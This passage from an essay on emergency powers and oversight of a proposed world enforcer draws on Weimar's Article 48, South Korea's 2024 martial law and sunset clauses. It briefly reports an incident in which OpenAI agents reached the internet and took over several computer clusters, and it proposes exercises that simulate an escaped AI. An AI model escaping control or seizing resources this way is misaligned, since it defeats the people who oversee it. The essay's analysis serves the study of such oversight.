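*q* is fixed in the model, but people catch more errors when they have longer to look. The judge in 1971 needed four days and a hearing to change his mind. The longest check worth having is therefore not usually the best one. Suppose a check catches about 63 per cent of errors in its first 20 minutes, 63 per cent of the remaining errors in the next 20, and so on. With hourly doubling and the other numbers unchanged, any check shorter than about an hour and 50 minutes is better than none, but the best one lasts about 40 minutes.

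Some threats have a fixed deadline, like the pathogen release that is six hours away. Waiting does no harm while there is still time for a raid, but after that it is too late to stop the release. A check that cannot finish in time is still worth having if *p·q·H* is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm from missing the deadline. Supporters of riding out a nuclear attack in effect accept this reasoning, since they would accept a terrible loss if the attack were real to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake.

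Removing the check may also raise *p*, because officials who know that somebody will examine an alarm have a reason not to raise a weak or dishonest one. Suppose the enforcer receives two bad alarms for every eight real ones with a check, as in the example, and four without it. The check then prevents two bad alarms and catches half of the other two, so the longest worthwhile check rises from 1.17 doubling times to about 2.25. For a threat that doubles every hour, that is two and a quarter hours instead of 70 minutes. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be for a world enforcer, so the doubling of bad alarms is a guess.

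The model also omits a drawback of checks, which is that they can wrongly block a response to a real threat. A council that was right about every false alarm but refused one real request in ten could be worse than no council at all. The officers who dismissed the false missile warnings were right each time, but they never had to judge a real one.

Finally, the enforcer can sometimes slow the threat while the check runs. Disconnecting a computer cluster or closing a laboratory's doors could make *d* much longer, and might do little harm if the alarm is false. Such a step still needs care, because it may not last. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July but rebuilt it soon afterwards. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

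### Which threats leave time for a check

Missiles in flight and some cyberattacks require a response within minutes or hours. An enforcer could have standing permission to take a few defensive steps against these, and leave retaliation for later. A spreading disease usually leaves days to respond, which is enough time for a decision by a court that sits at night or a legislature that can vote from home, if it starts at the first warning.

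A banned training run probably leaves an enforcer more time to act. The best public example is the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI began training it on 11 June, a month before the intrusion, according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on a talk by the company. A month would be enough for a council to vote on shutting down such a run and for a court to hear the developer's side. The seizure of an atomic plant, as Baruch described it, could have left even more time.

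This is a single case, though, and OpenAI was not hiding the run. An enforcer might discover a secret project only on its last day, or after training had finished. The threat can also change speed. The Hugging Face agents came out of a process that lasted weeks, then took over several computer clusters in half a day. One set of rules for AI would therefore fit badly. Founders could require the enforcer to get approval before stopping a run that is still in training, but let it disconnect a system immediately if the system escapes.

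The approval process would also have to start early, because faster judges would not make up for a late report. If OpenAI had been obliged to report to an outside body, that body would have had two weeks to act if told of the alert on 27 June, but only three days if told when the agents reached the internet on 8 July.

### What would show how common the fastest threats are

Nobody has a good count of threats that require a response within minutes. Public accounts probably exaggerate the share of emergencies that were very fast, because a threat stopped early, after days of ordinary discussion, rarely gets a detailed report. They also leave out false alarms. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 the American warning centre had kept no record of false messages caused by its own equipment, although its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year.

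For every serious alarm, a useful log would record when the first sign appeared, when somebody noticed it, and when the harm became irreversible. It would also record whether the threat was real and whether a reversible step would have been enough. Defence ministries, health agencies and AI companies already hold much of this information. Companies would need some protection for reporting near misses, since a developer that expects punishment for every alert has a reason to describe alerts as routine.

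Unannounced exercises could fill some of the gaps. One team would play a rogue laboratory or an escaped AI system, while a real duty officer and panel of judges responded. Organisers could measure how often the panel would have decided too late. Repeating the exercise with stronger AI systems would show whether the time available was shrinking.

Even a good log of alarms could not rule out rare cases that need a very fast response. If none of 100 serious alarms needed an answer within an hour, the true share could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. For an enforcer meant to stop catastrophes, those few cases could matter more than all the rest. Founders would probably have to plan for very fast threats before they knew whether any existed, and could use the log to help decide how narrow the exception could be.

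## Who can declare an emergency and who can end it

An emergency power is safer if whoever declares the emergency cannot also decide how long it lasts. The constitutions of Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–33) and present-day South Korea both let the president use emergency powers and let parliament order him to stop. German presidents avoided this check by dissolving parliament, and in 1933 Hitler's government used the same powers to destroy the republic. In South Korea, parliament ended President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law within hours in December 2024. He could not dissolve parliament, but the vote also depended on soldiers being slow to carry out his orders.

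### What Article 48 allowed

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president use the army against a German state that failed in its duties to the national government. It also let him take any measures he needed to restore public security and order when something seriously threatened them. To do so, he could suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech, freedom of assembly and property. Hugo Preuß, the lawyer who drafted the constitution, held that the president did not have to declare a state of emergency first.

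A minister had to countersign each measure, but the president appointed the ministers. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, without delay, and withdraw any measure if the Reichstag demanded it. State governments could take provisional measures in urgent cases, which the president or the Reichstag could also cancel. The last paragraph left the details to a later statute. The Reichstag never passed one, so German law never defined an emergency more precisely than a serious threat to public security and order.

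### How Preuß and Schmitt read it

Preuß and Carl Schmitt argued about Article 48 in print between 1921 and 1925. *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung* (Endo 2024) shows that they borrowed from each other and that both changed their minds, although scholars usually treat them as opposites.

In 1921 Schmitt called the power a commissarial dictatorship, meant to defend the constitution, but he thought the text contradicted itself. It allowed the president to do anything necessary, even attack towns with poison gas, and then gave him special permission to do lesser things such as banning newspapers. Preuß adopted Schmitt's label in 1923, when Germany was close to civil war. He wanted the president to have as much freedom as possible and thought the statute that would limit the president could wait for quieter times.

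By April 1924 Schmitt had found a way to make the text consistent. He now argued that the list of seven rights limited only what the president could suspend for everyone, and that in a particular case the president could also depart from other parts of the constitution. Few constitutional lawyers accepted this. Even on Schmitt's reading, the president could not abolish the constitution or the bodies that Article 48 itself relied on, which included the Reichstag. Schmitt also wanted the missing statute, and warned that the constitution might disintegrate if the Reichstag put it off indefinitely.

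He also noticed a gap: another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag, and nobody could then demand the withdrawal of an emergency measure until the next election. President Friedrich Ebert had dissolved the Reichstag only a month earlier, when deputies were trying to change some of the government's decrees. Schmitt was confident that the president would still hold an election within 60 days, as the constitution required. Endo finds this hard to believe, given that Schmitt later worked on the government's emergency plan of 1932.

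Preuß moved in the opposite direction. By May 1925, five months before his death, he wanted to delete the clause on urgent state measures, which Bavaria had used to defy a national law. He now insisted on reading the whole article narrowly, because officials could use a power meant to protect the constitution to undermine it. He also called the statute urgent. Endo suggests that Paul von Hindenburg's election as president three weeks earlier may have influenced him.

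The man who drafted the article asked for limits only after others had got used to governing without them. German constitutional lawyers agreed in 1924 that the statute was urgent, but the Reichstag did not pass it, even in the several fairly calm years that followed. The founders of a world enforcer could make the same mistake by creating it in a hurry and leaving the definition of an emergency to a later agreement. Any state that benefited from the vagueness would then have a reason to delay that agreement.

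### From putting down risings to passing budgets

Ebert, a Social Democrat who was president from 1919 to 1925, used Article 48 more than 130 times, mostly against armed risings and disorder. In October 1923 he used it to remove the government of Saxony, which included Communists. During the inflation of that year he also began to use it for economic measures, which stretched the words "security and order", although the danger to the republic was real.

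The decisive change came in 1930. Heinrich Brüning became chancellor in March without a Reichstag majority. When the deputies rejected his financial programme in July, Hindenburg put it into force by decree. On 18 July the Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, as Article 48 allowed. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and on 26 July, with no parliament sitting, he issued an expanded version of the decree. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

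The Social Democrats then stopped trying to revoke Brüning's decrees, because they feared that another election would help Hitler further. Most lawmaking moved from the Reichstag to the president, as the counts that historians usually give show. (Some give slightly different numbers of decrees.)

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
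| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

By September 1932 the government no longer hid its reason for dissolving the Reichstag. Franz von Papen, who had succeeded Brüning, obtained a dissolution order stating that the Reichstag might demand the repeal of the president's latest decree. The deputies hurried through a vote of no confidence, which Papen lost by 512 to 42, but the government called the vote invalid and stayed in office. The constitution let a president dissolve the Reichstag only once for the same reason, but this did little to restrain Hindenburg because each new decree gave him a new reason.

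### The seizure of Prussia

Papen had already used Article 48 against Prussia, Germany's largest state, which had about three in five Germans and its own large police force. Its Social Democratic premier, Otto Braun, had lost his majority in April 1932 but stayed on as caretaker because nobody could form another government. On 20 July Papen used a decree to make himself commissioner for Prussia and dismiss Braun and his ministers. He claimed that they could not keep order, and pointed to a street battle in Altona that had killed 18 people three days earlier. Papen's government had made such battles more likely in June by lifting a ban on the Nazi stormtroopers.

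The Prussian ministers went to the State Court in Leipzig rather than order their police to resist. Schmitt was one of the lawyers for the Reich. Within days the court refused to suspend the decree while it considered the case, and it did not rule until 25 October. It found that Prussia had not failed in its duties to the Reich. But it accepted that public order was in danger, and held that this allowed the president to transfer the ministers' powers temporarily to a commissioner. The ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in its own parliament and in the Reichsrat, the national chamber of the states.

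In practice, the Prussian ministers got their titles back, but the commissioners kept the police. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his associate Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry and so gained control of the police. The court's early refusal to suspend the decree probably mattered more than its final judgment, because by October the commissioners had spent three months replacing officials. A court overseeing a world enforcer would need the power to order it, while a case was still going on, to hand back what it had seized.

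### The Reichstag Fire Decree

On 27 February 1933 a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48 until further notice. It also let the national government take over the powers of the states. The police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents.

The Reichstag could not revoke the Fire Decree when it was issued, because Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February at Hitler's request. The Reichstag elected on 5 March had the legal right to revoke it, but the Nazis and their allies held a majority, and the Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad. It passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws alone and was set to expire in 1937. The Fire Decree stayed in force until 1945.

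### Whether the clause destroyed the republic

Many historians blame the parties and the people around Hindenburg more than Article 48 for the fall of the Weimar Republic. The last government with a majority collapsed in March 1930 in a quarrel over unemployment insurance, before Brüning issued any decrees. From then until 1932 the Reichstag could usually have revoked the decrees, but a majority chose not to. After the election of July 1932, Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so a vote to revoke a decree would have depended on parties that wanted to destroy the republic. Hindenburg used his ordinary power of appointment to make Hitler chancellor.

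Austria's experience supports this view. In March 1933 its chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, used an economic law left over from the First World War to begin ruling without parliament. A determined leader can find a legal pretext even without a clause like Article 48. Endo goes further and thinks the Weimar Republic would have fallen sooner without the powers in Article 48.

The law scholar Johnson (2020) argues in *Executives in Crisis* that an explicit emergency clause invites an executive to overreach and that a constitution can do without one, as the American one does. He chose his foreign examples, Weimar Germany, France under Charles de Gaulle and India under Indira Gandhi, because emergency clauses had helped dictatorial governments into power there, at least for a time. The examples show how such clauses fail but give little evidence of how often they do. Johnson does not claim that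 the clause was the only cause in these countries, and he quotes Posner and Vermeule's opinion that "other variables probably dominate".

Article 48 seems to have made the deadlock much easier to exploit, but not to have created it. Without the article, Brüning would have had to bargain with the Social Democrats in July 1930 or resign. Nobody can know whether the bargaining would have worked. The clause would also have been less dangerous if the president could not have dissolved the one body that could revoke his measures. A world enforcer should therefore have no say in when its overseers meet or who they are, though even a good rule will fail if the overseers cannot agree to use it.

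### How South Korea ended martial law in a night

The South Korean constitution gives parliament a similar right. A president who declares martial law must notify the National Assembly without delay, and must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members asks for this (Library of Congress, 2024).

Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralysing the state through impeachments and budget cuts. The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* contains the court's account of what followed. Soldiers landed by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the Assembly building. The police blocked the entrances, so some lawmakers climbed over fences and others never got in. Yoon told commanders to break down the door and pull the lawmakers out before there were enough of them to vote.

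About two and a half hours after the announcement, the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon's cabinet lifted it before dawn. Although troops had entered its building, the Assembly acted faster than the British House of Commons in 1982 or the American Congress in 2001.

South Korea's National Assembly succeeded partly because its vote settled the matter legally. In 1972, President Park Chung-hee declared martial law and dissolved the Assembly at the same time, leaving no legislature to object. The 1987 constitution removed the president's power to dissolve the Assembly, so Yoon could only issue a proclamation banning its activities, and the Constitutional Court later ruled that ban unconstitutional.

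The Assembly's decision was also simpler than the Reichstag's. Its members only had to agree to end martial law, which restored the situation of the day before. When the Reichstag revoked Brüning's decree, it left Germany without the taxes and spending cuts he wanted, and the parties that had voted together could not agree on a replacement.

The third reason was how people behaved that night. The Constitutional Court said that the Assembly managed to vote promptly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The motion needed 151 votes, so it would have failed if the troops had kept out another 40 members.

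Roman soldiers could hesitate and refuse an order, and the builders of an automated enforcer would have to design a substitute for that hesitation. They could program its systems never to enter the overseeing council's building, detain council members or interfere with their communications, whatever the emergency. This rule would be easier to define than an emergency because it does not require judging how serious a threat is.

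### Consent before and after a declaration

South Korea's constitution also required the cabinet to deliberate before a declaration, and that check failed. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office, and several testified that he simply told them what he had decided. He called others too late or not at all. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the Supreme Court concluded in a November 2026 ruling that the meeting was little more than a formality and could not have constrained him. Weimar's countersignature rule had a similar weakness, since a president can usually find ministers who will sign.

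The Assembly's own right also has a flaw. Woo Won-shik, the Assembly's speaker on the night of the vote, pointed out that a president can succeed by preventing the Assembly from acting. He thought this led to the idea of besieging the Assembly and arresting its speaker (Lee, 2026, *Assembly speaker vows to reform 'outdated' Constitution with local election referendum*). He wanted the constitution to require the Assembly's approval.

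According to The Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*, six parties proposed an amendment in 2026 under which a declaration of martial law would have lapsed if the Assembly rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. A president would have gained nothing legally by keeping lawmakers out, because martial law would have ended if they could not vote to approve it. The conservative opposition boycotted the vote in May, and the amendment failed. Park (2026), in *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*, reports that the new speaker was still promising a revision of the constitution in November.

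Lawmakers have changed the ordinary law in the meantime. Since July 2025, soldiers and police have needed the speaker's permission to enter the Assembly (International IDEA, *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach*, 2025). A president must also give the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet's deliberation before declaring martial law (The Asia Business Daily, *One Year Ago and the Challenges We Face Today*). Yoon ignored the existing rules, so the new ones may help mainly by making it clearer to a commander that an order is illegal.

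The United States has the opposite problem, since Congress can meet without difficulty but needs too many votes to end an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Johnson records that Trump vetoed the resolution and that its supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Because an override needs that majority in both houses, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of just over a third of one house.

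A world enforcer could follow the rule in the South Korean amendment. It would act against a fast threat without waiting for a council of states, but its emergency powers would lapse after 48 hours unless the council approved them. The council might be unable to meet during a real threat, perhaps because a pandemic or cyberattack had cut off its members, or because a state that wanted the enforcer to fail kept its delegates away. A standby panel in several countries would reduce this risk. The rule also would not check an irreversible action completed within 48 hours.

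### What happened to Yoon

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, which suspended his powers. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office by eight votes to none. The judges examined his claim that there had been a crisis. They noted that only two of the 22 impeachment cases he complained about were still pending, and that the budget he blamed had not yet passed. They also said that his suspicions of election fraud did not amount to a crisis. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, points out that Korean courts condemned earlier presidents' emergency decrees only after the country became a democracy.

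*Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the criminal trials were still going on in December 2026. In February a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He maintains that he used his authority legitimately. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and an appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027. A separate seven-year sentence, mainly for obstructing his arrest, became final in July.

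Courts found that former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol had sent drones into North Korea to provoke a reaction he could use as a pretext for martial law. On 4 December the Seoul High Court cut his sentence for this from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If the person who can declare an emergency can also create one, a rule that requires a real threat is not enough. A world enforcer could do the same by, for example, putting pressure on a government until it threatened war. Whoever reviewed the emergency would have to check both whether the threat was real and what caused it.

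Prosecutors have charged 75 people in all. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* reports first-trial sentences of nine to 18 years for five senior commanders, while courts have acquitted some lower-ranking defendants. The Supreme Court has confirmed that the declaration was unconstitutional, but it also ruled that a conviction for insurrection requires proof that the defendant at least accepted that the constitutional order might be overthrown.

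### How often emergencies lead to abuse

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, the political scientists Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. In the later version of their paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, the figure is 75 per cent. Both versions cover the same number of countries over the same years, so the estimate seems to depend quite a lot on the method of analysis.

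The 75 per cent figure is also relative. If a democracy had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, a 75 per cent increase would raise that to 7 per cent, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

It is harder to say whether emergencies cause the erosion. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. A leader who already plans to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, as the drone case suggests. A war or an economic collapse might also lead to both the emergency and the erosion.

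An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose democracies spend one year in five in a serious crisis, and the chance of erosion is 10 per cent in a crisis year and 4 per cent in a calm one, whether or not the government declares an emergency. Suppose also that governments declare emergencies in half of the crisis years and in 5 per cent of the calm ones. Then about 8.3 per cent of emergency years would see erosion, against 4.7 per cent of other years. The rate is about 76 per cent higher in emergency years, even though emergencies do no harm in this example. Researchers can adjust for the crises they can measure, but a leader's intentions are difficult to measure.

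The count may also miss abuse. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government under Narendra Modi has issued so many presidential orders that they amount to undeclared rule by decree. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracies mainly by strengthening the security apparatus and encouraging populist politics, and that emergency powers are a less likely route. If that is right, removing the emergency clause from a constitution would leave much of the danger in place.

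Turkey shows how an emergency can lead to the combination of powers that Weimar Germany's president held. After a failed coup in 2016, the government declared an emergency and dismissed or suspended about 130,000 people. While the emergency was still in force, voters narrowly approved major changes to the constitution. Johnson notes that these gave President Erdoğan sole authority both to declare emergencies and to dismiss parliament.

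The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared the emergency clauses that about nine in ten constitutions contain. In their study of natural disasters, basic rights suffered more where the constitution made it easier to declare an emergency, which supports requiring more than one person's consent. In disasters of similar severity, more people died where the clause gave the executive greater advantages. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Countries with powerful executives may differ in other ways that raise death tolls, so the clauses may not be the cause. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that giving the executive more power in an emergency saves lives. It is less relevant to threats that leave only minutes to respond, because governments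 usually have days or weeks to organise relief after an earthquake or a flood.

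## Whether expiry dates end emergency powers

The South Korean amendment that failed in 2026 would have ended martial law after 48 hours unless the Assembly approved it. This is a strict form of sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Sunset clauses have ended emergency powers in several countries, mostly where the people voting on renewal could safely refuse. They have had very little effect where the holder of the power controlled the vote.

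### How a sunset clause works

An expiry date doesn't change what the holder of an emergency power can do on the first day, but it means the power ends unless enough people agree to renew it, rather than continuing until enough people agree to end it. If one chamber of a parliament wants to end a power and the other wants to keep it, the power lapses only if it has an expiry date. The date also lets critics bargain for limits, because the government must ask for renewal by then to keep the power.

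These cases show that whether an expiry date ends emergency powers depends a good deal on who renews them. How often they must be renewed matters less than one might expect.

| Power | Who could renew it | Renewals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001 | The president, every year | 25 | Still in force |
| El Salvador's state of exception, March 2022 | The legislature, every 30 days | 57 | Still in force |
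| German Enabling Act, March 1933 | The Reichstag, after four years | 3 | Lasted until 1945 |
| French state of emergency, November 2015 | Parliament, every few months | 6 | Ended in 2017, when its main powers moved into ordinary law |
| German enabling act, December 1923 | The Reichstag, after ten weeks | 0 | Lapsed |
| US swine flu emergency, October 2009 | The president, after a year | 0 | Lapsed |

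### The ratchet and its doubters

Emergency powers often stay in place after the emergency has passed. Writers on the subject call this the ratchet, after a wheel that turns only one way, and give several causes. Once officials have used a power without disaster, the next government treats it as normal, much as Locke feared people would after a good prince's reign. The executive also knows more than anyone else about whether the threat has gone, and it loses the power if it admits the threat is over. Agencies hire staff and build cases around the power, and those staff want to keep it.

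Fear of blame also gives legislators a reason to renew emergency powers. One who renews a useless power will probably face no criticism, but one who ends it a week before an attack may lose her seat, even if the power would not have stopped the attack.

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule doubt most of this. They object that believers in the ratchet rarely explain why a government that can loosen its rules in a crisis cannot tighten them again afterwards. If every emergency permanently reduced liberty, Americans should have far less of it now than before the Civil War, two world wars and the Cold War, but in most respects they have more. Posner and Vermeule also point out that a lasting change may be good, because a crisis can reveal that the old rules were wrong.

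This is a strong argument against the claim that emergency powers are never rolled back, but a weaker one against the claim that particular powers persist, since a country can become freer overall while one emergency law stays in force for decades. A world enforcer would start with only a few powers, so its founders should worry more about one of them persisting than about how powers change on average.

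### American emergencies, renewed by the president

Becky Little writes on History's website that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. Under the Act, a new emergency expires after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue.

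The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted 48 national emergencies in force in early 2026. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* covers 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. By its dates, presidents had declared or renewed at least 47 of them in the previous year, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. In September, President Trump renewed the emergency over the 2001 attacks (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). An emergency concerning Iraq also remains in force, although President Obama cancelled its substantive provisions in 2014.

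The National Emergencies Act leaves renewal to the president, who gains from renewing and only has to publish a notice. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) notes that Trump extended his national energy emergency in January 2026 without any further explanation. Originally, both houses of Congress together could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, which is why Trump could keep the border emergency in place in 2019 by vetoing Congress's resolution to end it. If Congress does nothing, the power continues, which is the opposite of what a sunset clause is supposed to achieve.

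Presidents have nevertheless revoked about 30 of the emergencies on the Brennan Center's list, including those over South Africa in 1991 and Burma in 2016, though some revocations only moved the power into a newer order. This partly supports Posner and Vermeule, because emergency powers do end. But presidents usually chose to end them, and the expiry dates had little effect.

Only five emergencies seem to have ended because nobody renewed them, and most of those had a successor. One over Russian uranium expired in 2013, a year after President Obama had declared a new emergency that protected the same property. One from 2020 over critical minerals lapsed, but Trump later extended his energy emergency to cover minerals. Another from 2020, over the electricity grid, lapsed too, and he declared a new grid emergency in August 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares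 a National Emergency* (2026). A fourth, from 1980, covered trade with Iran, which is still covered by other emergencies. Only the swine flu emergency lapsed without another to cover the same subject, and the pandemic was over by then.

A deadline can also fail because nobody enforces it. The emergency behind many American sanctions on Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, but presidents have kept renewing it since.

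### El Salvador, renewed by a loyal legislature

Reformers in the United States want Congress to decide whether emergencies are renewed. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, thinks Congress now has an opportunity to begin constraining these powers. Bills in recent years would have ended an emergency after about 30 days unless Congress approved it. El Salvador already has a stricter rule, so it is a useful test of this approach.

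El Salvador's legislature approved the state of exception in March 2022, after gangs killed 62 people in one day. Police could then tap communications without a court order and hold people for 15 days before a hearing, instead of 72 hours, according to AP (2026). The constitution limits each suspension of rights to 30 days but allows successive extensions while the original causes persist. If the legislature does not pass an extension, the rights return automatically, according to Infobae's *La Asamblea Legislativa extiende el régimen de excepción por otros 30 días* (2026).

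El Salvador's legislature has passed every extension of the state of exception. The 57th passed on 24 November 2026 by 57 votes to one, with no committee stage, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). It runs until 26 December. The president's party dominated the legislature throughout, so the extensions were not independent tests. If they had been, each with a one in 20 chance of failing, the state of exception would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long.

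El Salvador's government first cited a wave of murders to justify its emergency powers, but its reasons for renewing them have changed. Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the government was citing gang recruitment of minors, encrypted messages and groups of young people who copied gang symbols. The government also claimed more than 1,377 days without a homicide, and has argued that ending the measure would put such gains at risk. A rise in murders would presumably have been a reason to renew too, so it is hard to see what result would lead the government to stop.

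Renewal does not prove abuse, however, because the deputies may be doing what their voters want. A governing-party deputy cited a poll in which 95 per cent of people backed the security policies (Infobae's *El Salvador suma una nueva extensión de régimen de excepción* (2026)). The rule has also had some effect, since the list of suspended guarantees has shrunk over the renewals and no longer includes freedom of association (Infobae's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026)). But the government has arrested more than 93,000 people, and Bukele himself says it has released 8,000 who were innocent. People who are wrongly arrested need a check that does not depend on public support.

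### The Enabling Act's two expiry clauses

The Enabling Act of 1933 was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the existing one. Hitler's main conservative partner, Alfred Hugenberg, left the cabinet in June 1933, but the government treated itself as the same one and kept its powers under the Act.

By the first expiry date, the Nazis had banned every other party. The Reichstag extended the Act in January 1937 and again in January 1939, and in May 1943 Hitler extended it indefinitely by his own decree. The renewals restrained nobody, but they helped make arbitrary rule look lawful, which is Dyzenhaus's objection to grey holes.

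The expiry date failed because renewal was left to the Reichstag, which in 1933 had given the cabinet enough power to destroy its independence within four years. A world enforcer that could influence elections or remove governments during its first term could likewise destroy the independence of the states that had to renew its powers. The first expiry date would therefore have to come before the enforcer could plausibly gain that influence.

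### France and the move into ordinary law

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of November 2015, under a 1955 law. That law lets the government act alone for 12 days, after which parliament must vote. Parliament extended the emergency six times. In March 2016 the government abandoned a proposal to write the state of emergency into the constitution. Gerkrath's *Constitutional engineering of State of exception regimes within the European Union* mentions the proposal.

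On 14 July 2016 President Hollande said that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for six months. The emergency had not prevented the attack, but letting it lapse so soon afterwards would have been very hard to defend.

France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, just after a new anti-terrorism law had taken over its main powers. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security zones without a court's approval. They now needed a judge's permission to search a home, which they had not needed for most of the emergency. The powers in the new law were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament moved the date to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

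The French deadline forced the government to bargain, and the powers that survived were milder. But they now apply all the time, without a declared emergency or an expiry date that would force anyone to defend them. Turkey made a similar but harsher change. Its emergency ended in July 2018 after seven extensions, but President Erdoğan has since governed by decree under the amended constitution, as the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes. From 2015, Hungary's government instead relied on successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine.

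### Powers that did lapse

The Weimar Republic passed two enabling acts in 1923, ten years before Hitler's, and both ended as their terms required. In October, during the inflation, the Reichstag let the cabinet make economic laws, but only while the same parties governed. That act lapsed within weeks, when the Social Democrats left the coalition. The second act, passed in December, had an expiry date of 15 February 1924 and lapsed that day. The country and the legal device were the same as in 1933, but in 1923 the cabinet depended on rival parties that could withdraw their support.

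American surveillance law gives a more recent example. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date on 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was the basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed in 2013. The 2015 deadline then forced Congress to vote, and it ended the bulk collection. The provision itself lapsed in March 2020, when the House and the Senate could not agree on terms. The expiry date reversed the burden as intended, but the public knew about the bulk collection only because of a leak.

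Many Covid-19 powers also ended. Estonia and Romania had notified the Council of Europe that they were departing from their human rights commitments, and both withdrew the notices about two months later, in May 2020, as Gerkrath records. Romania then governed under a milder "state of alert" until 2022. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers lapsed in March 2022. But British ministers had imposed the lockdowns, which restricted people most, mainly under a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date.

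Even when an expiry date is enforced, a leader may turn to another legal power. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and he replaced them under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that allows tariffs for 150 days. When the 150 days ran out in July, he announced new tariffs under another section of the act, one without such a limit (Richardson 2026, *July 26, 2026*).

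Emergency powers that end on schedule probably get less attention than those that outlast their expiry dates. The cases here are well-known ones, not a random sample, so they cannot show how often sunset clauses work.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman's 2004 Yale Law Journal article, *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed a stronger sunset clause. The executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need a 60 per cent majority, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60 per cent for every extension after the first.

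Ackerman's rule gradually hands the decision to the minority. After six months, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency, so the government would have to keep its measures acceptable to part of the opposition. French history suggests that this could matter. In May 2016, two months before the attack in Nice, the National Assembly approved the third extension by 46 votes to 20 in a nearly empty chamber. That was about 70 per cent of the votes, but Ackerman's rule would have required 80 by then. More deputies would surely have turned up if the threshold had mattered, but the government would have had to work to win the vote.

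Requiring a larger majority for each extension protects a country that still has an opposition, but it would have done nothing in El Salvador, where 57 of the 60 deputies voted for the latest extension. Nor would it have stopped the Enabling Act, which passed by 444 votes to 94, about 83 per cent of the votes cast, with the Communists absent.

Vermeule objects that Ackerman's proposal is self-defeating. Ackerman wants the framework because he thinks legislators panic after an attack and give the executive too much power. Vermeule argues that legislators who panic that badly will also repeal the framework or pass a statute that goes around it, which an ordinary majority can do, and that legislators calm enough to respect the framework hardly need it.

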